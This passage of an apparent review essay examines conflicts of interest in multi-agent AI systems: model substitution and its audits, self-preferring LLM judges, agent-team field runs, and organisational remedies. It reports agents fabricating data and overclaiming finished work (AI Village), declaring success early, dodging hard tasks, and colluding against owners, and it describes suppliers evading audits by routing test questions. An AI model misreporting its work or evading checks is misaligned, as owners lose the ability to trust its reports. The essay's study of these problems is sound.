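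All this shows what a supplier could gain. The most direct evidence of what suppliers actually do is *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), which audited 15 real services and found behaviour consistent with deliberate padding in 7. The audit relies on saturation, meaning that pushing a model to write more has less effect if something is already pushing it in the same way. The auditors therefore push each service to write more and look at how it responds. The results do not prove that the padding is deliberate, because a model that is wordy for innocent reasons might respond in much the same way.

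When a supplier misreports a count, the conflict is entirely in the supplier's business, and the model may have done what the owner wanted. If the supplier trained the model to be wordy because wordiness brings in more revenue, the conflict would also be in the training target and would affect every team that used the model. None of these works shows a supplier doing that. The incentive also depends on the contract, since a supplier that charges a flat monthly fee saves money when its model writes less.

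### Getting a different model from the one on the invoice

A supplier can also save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a smaller model from the same family and a compressed version of the promised model as likely substitutes. A supplier may also switch models for a more innocent reason, such as heavy demand. In either case, an owner who tested a team of agents with one model may end up running it with another, which could behave differently.

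Buyers of models face a problem similar to adverse selection in the used-car market. Unlike a used car, which stays the same after the sale, a model can be changed by its supplier from one request to the next.

The obvious checks work poorly. Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, and at best got the family and the developer. Questions about size or compression got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but their accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model. Standard exams didn't help much either. On one of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%. (In such a case the customer may lose little in quality, though Cai and colleagues warn that compression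 could affect safety in ways an exam doesn't measure.)

A customer also can't check which model a supplier is using just by running the same model and comparing answers. Cai and colleagues removed the randomness from two models and sent 100 questions to various services. No service matched the researchers' own copies on every question, because hardware and software differ. A supplier can also recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the real model.

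Statistical tests instead compare many answers. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses ordinary questions, which make the test harder for the supplier to spot. For each question, it ranks the supplier's answer among answers from the auditor's own copy of the model. If both come from the same model, the supplier's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. But honest suppliers also choose different settings, and a test that allows for this can lose most of its ability to catch cheating.

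Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by looking for individual answers that don't fit. They run the advertised model themselves and calculate how surprising it would find each word of the supplier's answer. An answer's score is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An honest supplier's unusual settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the testers first choose the temperature that brings the average score to zero. They then count the answers that still score above 3. If the supplier sends one request in ten to another model, about 20 of 200 answers come from that model, and some of those should score above 3. In one set-up, the test raises an alarm when more than 5 answers score that high.

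The table below gives the chance that 200 requests will catch a supplier that replaces 10% of its answers. The "short" requests had fixed settings and a 30-token limit, while the "ordinary" ones used the supplier's own settings.

| Model sold | Model substituted | Short | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by a third party | 33% | 69% |
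| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% at the 26 services that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. They relied on the services' own descriptions and a short check to class them, so some could have been cheating undetected. They simulated the substitution by mixing in real answers from the cheaper models.

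The test almost never detected the previous release of the same model when the developer served it with ordinary settings, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. It almost never flagged three Qwen services that openly used heavy compression, so it probably wouldn't reveal secret compression. In 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged a service that openly added its own instructions to each request, although adding instructions isn't substitution. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model, so the method can't check models such as Claude or GPT whose weights are private.

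Hardware can provide stronger proof, because some newer chips can run a model in a sealed area and certify which program ran there. In tests by Cai and colleagues, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3% under heavy load and by 15% for a single request. But the supplier has to agree to offer this certification. Gabison and Xian note that warranties and track records can help a buyer tell good suppliers from bad ones. Such a certificate could do the same, since a cheating supplier would find it hard to provide one.

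Substitution in practice is better documented than padding, though the evidence concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used "fingerprints" of resellers' answers to check whether they came from the advertised models. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Another charged 9% above the official rate for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched a Qwen model. A fingerprint can be wrong, but mistaking GPT-5 for a 9-billion-parameter model would be a large error. These cases are weak evidence about large developers that sell their own models directly and have more reputation to lose.

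### Models that grade their own family

Firms often have one model grade another's work, as the reviewer does at the invoicing firm. If the grader favours its own output, or that of models from the same developer, it will let more of their mistakes through. (A grader trained together with the model it grades has further problems, which resemble those of the coder and the tester.)

In an early measurement from 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to call these differences a bias.

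The main objection to treating high self-scores as bias is that a good model may deserve them. Of the ten models tested as judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave itself and those it gave others, but nearly every other judge also rated its work among the best. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference overall, although the judges varied a lot. However, telling a judge that work was its own or another model's did bias the scores.

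*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a subtler form of the objection. Researchers often look at cases where a judge preferred its own wrong answer, in order to exclude praise that was deserved. This can overstate self-preference, because a model gets a question wrong when it finds the question hard, and it will probably also be bad at judging other answers to that question. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for another model's wrong answers to the same questions 55% of the time. Only 5 points are self-preference, and the rest is lack of skill.

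Some bias seems to survive such controls. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and fitted a model of roughly this form:

log-odds of "unacceptable" = judge's strictness + writer's failure rate + c × (1 if same family, otherwise 0).

The first two terms account for differences in how harsh the judges are and how good the writers are, so c measures whether a judge treats its own family differently. It was negative, meaning that judges were modestly less likely to reject answers from their own family.

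*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reached a similar result for medical answers by a different method. It compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer first and the others rank it third on average, the two-place difference can't be due to the answer's quality, unless the outside judges share a mistake. The models' preference for their own answers persisted after allowing for answer order and generous judges, and removing the scoring guide didn't weaken it. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%, so a firm gains little by hiding the names.

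These findings conflict with the study that included Kimi K2.6, which found no self-preference. The studies used different tasks, judges and controls, so both could be right about the cases they tested. Together, they suggest that raw comparisons exaggerate the bias but that some judges do have a real bias on some tasks, so an owner can't assume that all graders are equally biased.

If judges favour their own work without knowing whose it is, they must be responding to something in the text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined writing style and the data used in later training as possible causes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looked for family preference among judges that never graded their own answers. It also recorded the probability each judge assigned to the words of an answer, to test whether familiarity with the wording explained the preference.

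A preference for familiar wording would be a habit in the model, but it becomes a conflict of interest when it leads a reviewer to pass worse work, even if no one ever rewarded the reviewer for loyalty. If the reviewer instead passes the yen error because it would have made the same error itself, the problem is a shared blind spot, which more skill would fix. The supplier's business interests could also contribute, since a company that sells both the coder and the reviewer looks better when the reviewer approves. But the same leniency would appear even if the company had never thought about it, and none of these studies found that a developer had trained a grader to favour its own products.

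## Observation of agent teams at work

Developers have let teams of agents work on projects, mostly writing software, for half a day to several weeks. In most of these runs, nobody set up a conflict of interest beforehand, so any conflict between the agents would have arisen by accident.

### Eighty agents and a fantasy game

Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. An agent opened a merge request to add a change to the shared code. If another agent had changed the same lines in the meantime, this caused a merge conflict, and someone had to reconcile the two versions. Merge conflicts can easily occur even between agents with identical goals.

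Anthropic compared five Claude models by the fraction of merge requests that reached the shared code and by how much the agents worked on the same files. To measure this overlap, it averaged the proportion of each of an agent's files that other agents had written, weighting each file by the proportion the agent wrote. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another would score (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2, or about 0.13.

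The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst. In teams of 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 merge requests respectively but left most unmerged, and the merged fraction fell steeply as teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but only because their agents hardly touched one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

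The older models' trouble looks like miscoordination. The agents often abandoned requests that clashed with others, whereas an agent that cared mainly about its own code would presumably have tried hard to get it merged. But the merge counts also fit a conflict of interest with the owner, because agents that training had rewarded more for starting new work than for repairing old work would have abandoned their requests too.

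The games were bad no matter which model built them. They didn't run at a speed people could follow, and their interfaces were baffling. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, a lack of skill that better teamwork wouldn't fix.

Anthropic also varied the instructions by telling the agents to form teams, specifying which teams to form, or naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it. None of these changes made much difference. A chief that can't plan a game would be little help even if the other agents followed it, so this result doesn't show whether they were willing to follow.

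Agents had less trouble on a job with independent parts. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and review one another's findings. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. If one agent missed a flaw, the other agents' work wasn't affected.

### The hard tasks nobody took

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, ran much larger teams in early 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a first design in which all agents had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before editing. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then removed the locks, but the agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes instead, and took no responsibility for the whole project.

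This resembles free-riding. An agent whose training rewarded finished tasks might well prefer an easy task to a hard one that could fail, even though the owner needs the hard one done. But an agent that wanted only what the owner wanted might also have chosen small changes, because large ones were more likely to clash with other agents' work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that another agent will change any given file in the meantime. A change to one file then has a 95% chance of avoiding a clash, but a change to 20 files has only a 36% chance. Lin writes in a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that the agents "avoided contention and conflict", which fits the second explanation.

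Cursor solved most of the problem by separating planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. The new design both assigned each hard task to a worker and reduced clashes, so its success doesn't show whether agents had chosen easy work because nobody was responsible for the hard tasks or because they were avoiding clashes. An owner could test this by giving one agent a hard task and sole access to the files it needs. If the agent still chose easy work, avoiding clashes couldn't be the reason.

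A later Cursor design shows how easily an agent's overload can be mistaken for laziness. One lead agent had to plan, research, hand out tasks, review code, merge the results and decide when the job was finished. It went to sleep at random, refused to hand out more than a few tasks, and declared the job done too early. Lin concluded that the agent had too many duties at once and divided them among several agents.

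Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a better candidate for a real conflict of interest. Agents avoided changing a program's core code even when it needed changing. Lin thinks they learned this from working on existing programs alongside people, where such caution is usually wise, but doesn't report a test of this explanation. If Lin is right, a habit from earlier training pushed the agents toward a worse program than the owner wanted. Cursor responded by allowing agents to break core code if they left a comment explaining why.

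The same account describes planners that knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. Lin attributes this to "two pictures of reality", although it looks like rivalry. Cursor had the planners record their decisions in shared design documents, and a separate agent reconciled any contradictions. When workers' changes conflicted, the workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so Cursor gave these cases to a neutral agent too.

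Cursor tested its old and new systems on the same task with the same models. The teams had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests that would grade them. With the model Grok 4.5, the results were:

| | Old system (paused within two hours) | New system (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
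| Merge conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old team's 54 packages included three that did the same job, because planners had duplicated each other's work. Both runs used the same model, so its training can't explain the difference. But the new system changed many things at once, including the software that stored the code. It also had agents to settle disputes, which could suppress a conflict of interest as well as a misunderstanding. The result shows that most of the clashes were avoidable, but it doesn't show that the planners had wanted the same thing all along.

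Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* offers cleaner evidence of miscoordination. It describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests to fix. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had an established compiler, GCC, compile most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent faced different bugs and they could make progress in parallel again. This changed only how the work was divided, which probably would not have resolved a real conflict of interest.

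### What the developers left out

Companies choose which runs to publish and how to describe them. Cursor's agents built a web browser in about a week, and the company's first account presented it as real progress on an ambitious project. Two days later, in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported that the code didn't compile and that none of about 100 recent versions compiled cleanly. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees.

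In the follow-up, Lin explains that Cursor tolerated errors on purpose. When every change had to be error-free, one typo could halt the team, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. That is a reasonable trade-off, but the first account didn't mention it. A company that leaves out compiler errors may also leave out conflicts between agents, or mention only those that its new product fixes.

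Cursor's first account also left out how a single agent had done on the browser. Lin later wrote that a single agent soon lost track of the job and kept declaring success too early. An improved set-up could produce a simple browser, but Lin judged that one agent would take far too long to build a complete one. Neither account compares the team with a single agent that had the same model and budget. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes later used one agent to build a simpler browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. This is only an informal comparison, because the two browsers had different aims and a person guided the single agent.

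### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, is easier for outsiders to check, since anyone can watch the agents and read their logs. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and the organisers set a new goal every few weeks, such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews nine months in which 19 models pursued 16 goals.

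In the most damaging mistake, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents accepted it too readily, and the whole group lost more than eight hours. This could happen even among agents with the same interests.

Agents that dropped their goal are harder to classify. o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned tasks and worked on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. If their training had left them with a preference for spreadsheets, this was a conflict of interest, even though no company would have intended it. They may instead have lost track of the goal, which would be a lack of skill. Tekofsky notes that the later GPT-5.2 hasn't shown this behaviour, but it could either lack the preference or be better at keeping track of its goal.

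Some agents also exaggerated. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have finished more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. To find out how often agents lied on purpose, the organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. They found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. The agents made other self-serving false claims without any sign of intent in their reasoning. The true number of deliberate lies could therefore be higher, or the agents may have believed those claims.

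Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports observations of the Village from 2026, when it had grown to 27 agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress and then stopped work 80 minutes early. This came after a series of short sessions with technical faults, though it would look like shirking in a log.

The agents also misread one another's motives. In a game the organisers set up, agents chosen by a dice roll had to sneak a reference to an egg into the shared code without getting caught. A DeepSeek model noticed untidy spacing in GPT-5's code, turned the spaces into a string of Es and Gs, and suspected they hid a reference to an egg. They didn't, but the group voted GPT-5 out. People who read transcripts for signs of selfishness can make a similar mistake, especially if they already expect to find it.

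Tekofsky treats the Village as evidence of what can happen, without estimating how often. Each model has only one agent there, whose memory builds up over months, so a strange habit may come from that agent's history rather than from the model. In a few separate trials, a single agent typically did about as well as the whole Village.

### Counting failures in transcripts

Researchers have also labelled large numbers of transcripts by type of failure. The best-known classification is MAST, which has 14 failure types. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it from runs of seven systems for building agent teams and used it to label 1,642 transcripts.

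| Class of failure | Share of failures | Types that could hide a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | ignoring the task or one's assigned role |
| Between agents | 32.35% | withholding information (0.85%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | stopping too early, approving work without a proper check |

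The two types of failure that most resemble selfishness, withholding information and ignoring other agents, make up less than 3% of the failures. Even these needn't involve a conflict of interest. An agent may withhold a fact because it doesn't realise that anyone needs it. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar behaviour can have different causes.

A conflict could more easily go unnoticed among the verification failures, because a transcript may not show whether carelessness, lack of skill or a habit rewarded in training led a reviewer to approve faulty code. The count also misses conflicts that don't look like failures, such as when two agents each meet their own targets but the owner loses money. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and others of that period, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's teams fail.

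*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 debates in which a group of agents reached a wrong answer. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from a mistake or use a correction, and in 83.4% the group made a bad decision, such as agreeing too early. Agents very rarely refused outright to revise their answers.

Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% also contained at least one error. But some types of error were much more common in failed debates. For example, the agents stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, which suggests that many of these groups had failed because they didn't know enough.

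In other cases a group fails even though its members have all the facts between them. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only individual agents held favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Anthropic found that members either didn't volunteer what only they knew or didn't press it once the others had agreed, and both can happen without a conflict of interest.

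Pitre and colleagues used AI models to label their transcripts, and the labels matched those of human annotators fairly well. AI labels aren't always reliable, though. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, gave three AI judges the same final answers and correct solutions, and the judges disagreed about why runs had failed. Judges that disagree about why a run failed are unlikely to be reliable about whether an agent intended the failure.

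### A thousand agents and one theorem

The clearest success is the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. This took 30 hours according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and 28.7 hours according to Martin and four co-authors at the company, who also describe how the team was organised.

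The team had to prove the theorem and 59 intermediate statements. It started with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 smaller results that an earlier team had proved. One lead agent had instructions to divide the work among 999 helpers, who were told to ask the lead if a task was unclear. No person directed the team during the run, although the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left.

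Each agent wrote proofs in its own copy of the files and submitted them to a shared collection, where a program checked them. The agents also shared a database in which they claimed tasks, kept notes and recorded finished work. Such a database can handle simultaneous changes without mixing them up, so if two agents try to claim the same task, it can accept one claim and show the other agent that the task is taken. Cursor's early agent teams had tried much the same with a file and a lock.

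When Anthropic first tried to produce the proof, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. It fixed this with a platform showing which statements were still unproved and ready to work on. More recently, when 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Both problems can arise even when agents have the same goals. Since 1,000 agents can waste a lot of effort and still finish a proof, the finished proof doesn't rule out duplicated work or competition for tasks.

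The task itself probably left little room for conflict. Even an agent that cared only about getting its own statement accepted would have to do what the owner wants, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A coder could try to persuade a lenient reviewer. One agent's valid proof also can't make another's invalid as long as the definitions stay the same, whereas Carlini's agents often broke old software features when they added new ones. Finally, agents can build on any valid proof of a statement, so they don't need to fight over whose version to use. The three copies did fight over this when they were told to rewrite one program in different languages.

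Some conflicts could remain. Agents might all claim the easy statements, or use more than their share of computing power. They might also write proofs that the checker accepts but no person can read. The first version of the Fermat proof ran to 13 million lines, and the new one still has nearly two million. An owner who wanted a readable proof would have to reward that separately.

Few jobs have a checker this good. Carlini warns that the program checking the agents' work must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. His agent team's compiler could produce a working version of Linux for ordinary PCs, but only because it handed one stage to GCC. Checking the result also doesn't control how agents reach it. Agents can fail by cooperating rather than conflicting, and Anderson describes some that, in 2026, worked together against their owners' wishes.

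## Trials of remedies in how teams are organised

An owner who rents trained models can't change how their training divided credit, and their behaviour stays fixed, like that of Kimi K2.5's frozen subagents. But the owner can choose how many agents share a job, who leads them, what rewards their instructions mention, and whether some should oppose the others. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in 2026.

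### One agent instead of several

The simplest remedy is to give the whole job to one agent, so that there are no other agents for it to conflict with. *Worse Together* tested this in simulations where several people shared a scarce resource. In one version, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. In another, a single agent served everyone. The researchers ran 77 scenarios in four environments, with up to five models.

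In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers wanted computing jobs run overnight on a budget too small for all of them. In another, four programmers each wanted a fix added to the shared code before a release, but the test machines couldn't check all the fixes in time. The third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant taking a routine patient's slot and rebooking that patient. The last was a shared food order or trip booking in which one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

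The single agent did better in all four. With Claude Opus 5, the results in three of them were:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Release queue | value of added fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | urgent patient seen in time and moved patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

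In the group orders, the single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Messages didn't always help the teams. Opus 5 scored only 7% on the overnight budget without them. But in the clinic, in the runs that allow a comparison, it scored 81% without messages and 70% with them, perhaps because its agents could still read the shared patient notes.

These agents served people with different goals, unlike a team with one owner. The single agent saw every request and had no one person to favour, so the gap mixes the effects of conflict and of scattered information. A one-owner team in the same position would have less to disagree about, so the gap is a rough upper limit on how much conflict would harm its results.

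Even here, selfishness explains less than one might expect. In the budget environment, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Free-riding doesn't explain this well, because an idle agent left its own user's jobs undone. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day because they wouldn't move somebody else's routine appointment, whereas a selfish agent would have moved it. Missing information wasn't usually the reason either. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient had arrived over several calls and Opus 5 missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

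Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) provides a more direct comparison for one owner with one goal. Vals AI, a company that tests models, had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications, both alone and as a lead with up to five subagents at a time. It also varied reasoning effort, a setting for how much the models reason before acting. It scored each application by the share of its tests that passed.

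| Model and effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Cost alone | Cost as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

(Costs are averages per application.)

Using a team multiplied the bill by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.1. Of the gains in score, only Sol's 7.3 points at medium effort were statistically significant. Most of the extra money went on reading, because each subagent has its own context, containing the specification and its work so far, and the software resends all of it to the model at each step. At maximum effort, using a team cut Sol's typical run from 38 minutes to 28, but Opus teams took more than twice as long as a single agent. Opus alone at medium effort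 did about as well as the maximum-effort Sol team for less than half the money, so changing the model may be a better use of the budget than adding agents.

The team that gained used the model that did worst alone. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* reports the same pattern across 260 configurations with equal tools and computing budgets. A single agent's score was the best predictor of whether a team helped, and above a certain score, extra agents were unlikely to help. That threshold correctly predicted 94% of further cases on two sets of coding and computer tasks. Tao Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested the older model GPT-4.1 and found that at most one of six team designs beat a single agent with the same tools. The other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower and cost more relative to their accuracy.

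None of these comparisons measured conflicts of interest. They show only that an owner often loses little by using one agent instead of a team. A single agent can still have a conflict with its owner, for example if its training rewarded passing tests by any means. Merging a coder and a reviewer into one agent ends any conflict between them, but also removes the independent review that the owner wanted.

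### Leaders, priorities and gates

An owner who needs a team can change how the team makes decisions. *Worse Together* tested several such changes and found that what worked depended on the environment.

One trial on the overnight budget added a leader that had no jobs of its own and whose role was to get the most value from the budget. Teams with a leader beat teams without one at every size, whether the leader controlled the jobs or only gave advice. When the leader was also instructed to rank jobs by value, the teams beat the single agent with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. A leader requires one more agent and can become a bottleneck, as happened at Cursor when it gave a lead agent too many duties.

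Teams working on the release queue hardly needed a leader once they had a shared order of priority. On their own, they rarely added the most valuable fixes first. The researchers then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a leader drop the last fix on the list. Teams of either Claude model now achieved 97% of the best possible value, more than the single agent had. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the list and no leader, and so did Sonnet 5 teams whose agents were also told to drop the last fix. A single owner can always supply a common ranking, and these agents apparently followed one even when it put their own user last.

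In the clinic, instructions were enough to prevent most failures. The researchers told the agents to offer urgent patients only a same-day visit, to act on information from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both final rates are higher than the single agent's, but the single agent did not have these instructions.

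The group orders failed because of timing. In nearly every run, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs the message hadn't yet reached that agent's context when it paid. Letting only a leader pay therefore made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 47% succeeded with a leader and 46% with no change. A gate that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. For Sonnet 5, the gate raised the rate from 30% to 62%.

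The gate and the clinic instructions gave no agent a new reason to care about the others, so those failures look like miscoordination. The release queue is harder to classify, because telling agents to follow a common list can settle a real conflict as well as a misunderstanding.

Teams can also neglect a duty that no agent has been given. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams with single agents on ten consulting proposals and two software projects, one of which was a program for deciding which patients with suspected sepsis to treat first. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's. Making one agent responsible for safety reliably fixed this, as did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. Group chat didn't reliably fix it, and neither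 did having the agents criticise each other's work. The gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so an owner can't count on a better model to close it.

A larger reorganisation produced the most striking gain. In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol agents attempted 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. It looked for alternatives to the first line of reasoning, then had a team check each promising answer.

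This remedy almost certainly improved poor search rather than reducing conflict. Independent agents can't obstruct each other, yet they did worst. Lattimer and colleagues blame "idea basins", lines of reasoning that a system settles into and doesn't leave, and even a single, perfectly loyal agent could get stuck in one. The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems, so the advantage over independent agents is large, but the five-problem advantage over the ordinary team could be chance. In a separate test, the researchers arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as several teams. The better arrangement gained up to 13 points, but which was better depended on the task.

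### Payments inside the team

Economists would try to change what each agent gains. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, built a payment scheme called MAC-SPGG on the public-goods game. The agents work in sequence, and each sees the work of the previous agent or of all earlier ones. Agent i's payoff is

R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n) C − P × (1 if C < B, otherwise 0) + γ (c_i/B) C.

Here c_i is the quality of the agent's own work and ℓ_i is the amount of resources that work used, such as tokens. C is the quality of the final result, B is the pass mark and n is the number of agents. The agents share a reward of ρ times the final quality, and each receives a penalty of P if the result fails. The last term is a bonus that grows with both the agent's own work and the result.

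Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a plan that no agent would want to change at any point in the sequence. In that equilibrium every agent contributes and the job succeeds. But one condition is that ρ/n exceeds the cost of an extra unit of quality, even at full effort. With three agents and ρ = 1.8, each agent gets back 0.6 for every unit it adds, so it gains by slacking if a unit costs 1 but not if it costs 0.5. The condition allows only the second case, in which an agent would make a full effort without any bonus or fine. The theorem therefore leaves out most of the problem that the scheme is meant to solve.

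In an example from the 2025 preprint of *Everyone Contributes!* where the condition fails, three agents can each contribute between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium they contribute 0.267, 1 and 1. These figures are consistent with a cost of 1 per unit. The preprint's bonus depends on the previous agent's contribution, so at that cost an agent's net gain per unit is −1 + 0.6 + 1.5 × (previous contribution). The first agent has no predecessor, so it loses 0.4 on every unit. It still contributes 0.267 because that is just enough to make working worthwhile for the second agent (1.5 × 0.267 = 0.4). The scheme gets the task done, but the first agent contributes only about a quarter as much as each of the others.

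In the experiments, the payoffs trained only small networks that chose six settings for each language model, such as how random its output should be and how long it could run. The language models themselves were frozen. A team of three small models solved 93% of a set of school maths problems with the scheme and 79% without it. The strongest model alone, given a few worked examples, solved 92%. On 100 general-knowledge questions, the team scored 78% with the scheme and 72% without it. The order of the agents made a bigger difference. One such team scored only 48% on the same questions when the smallest model went last.

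The scheme also used fewer tokens than the other team methods in the comparison. But Liang and colleagues don't report results for a team whose settings were tuned only for the final score, so the gains could come from better settings, regardless of which payoff the networks were trained on.

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the models instead negotiate payments in words. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and offers or asks for compensation. Afterwards, the agents estimate what each contributed and divide the reward. In the simplest test, one agent could pull a lever at a cost of 1 so that another could leave through a door and collect 10. Without negotiation, neither agent helped the other. Under the scheme, the agent at the door pays 5.5 to the one at the lever, and each ends up with 4.5.

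In a harder test, four heroes had ten turns to defeat a monster. A hero earned 2 points for an attack but 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention, although the team needed all three to win. With ordinary negotiation, the agents favoured attacks and neglected to draw the monster's attention. Agents using Shapley-Coop shared that job and played better.

The division of rewards was less convincing on a simulated software job. It gave 25% each to the chief technology officer, who had made two design decisions, and the programmer, who had written most of the code and fixed three bugs. A standard measure of contribution gave the officer 5% to 12% of the credit and the programmer 31% to 47%. The printed formula for dividing rewards also isn't quite a Shapley value. It uses an agent's contribution to the full team instead of its contribution to every smaller group, so the average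 reduces to an ordinary difference reward.

### Does a stated payoff move a model?

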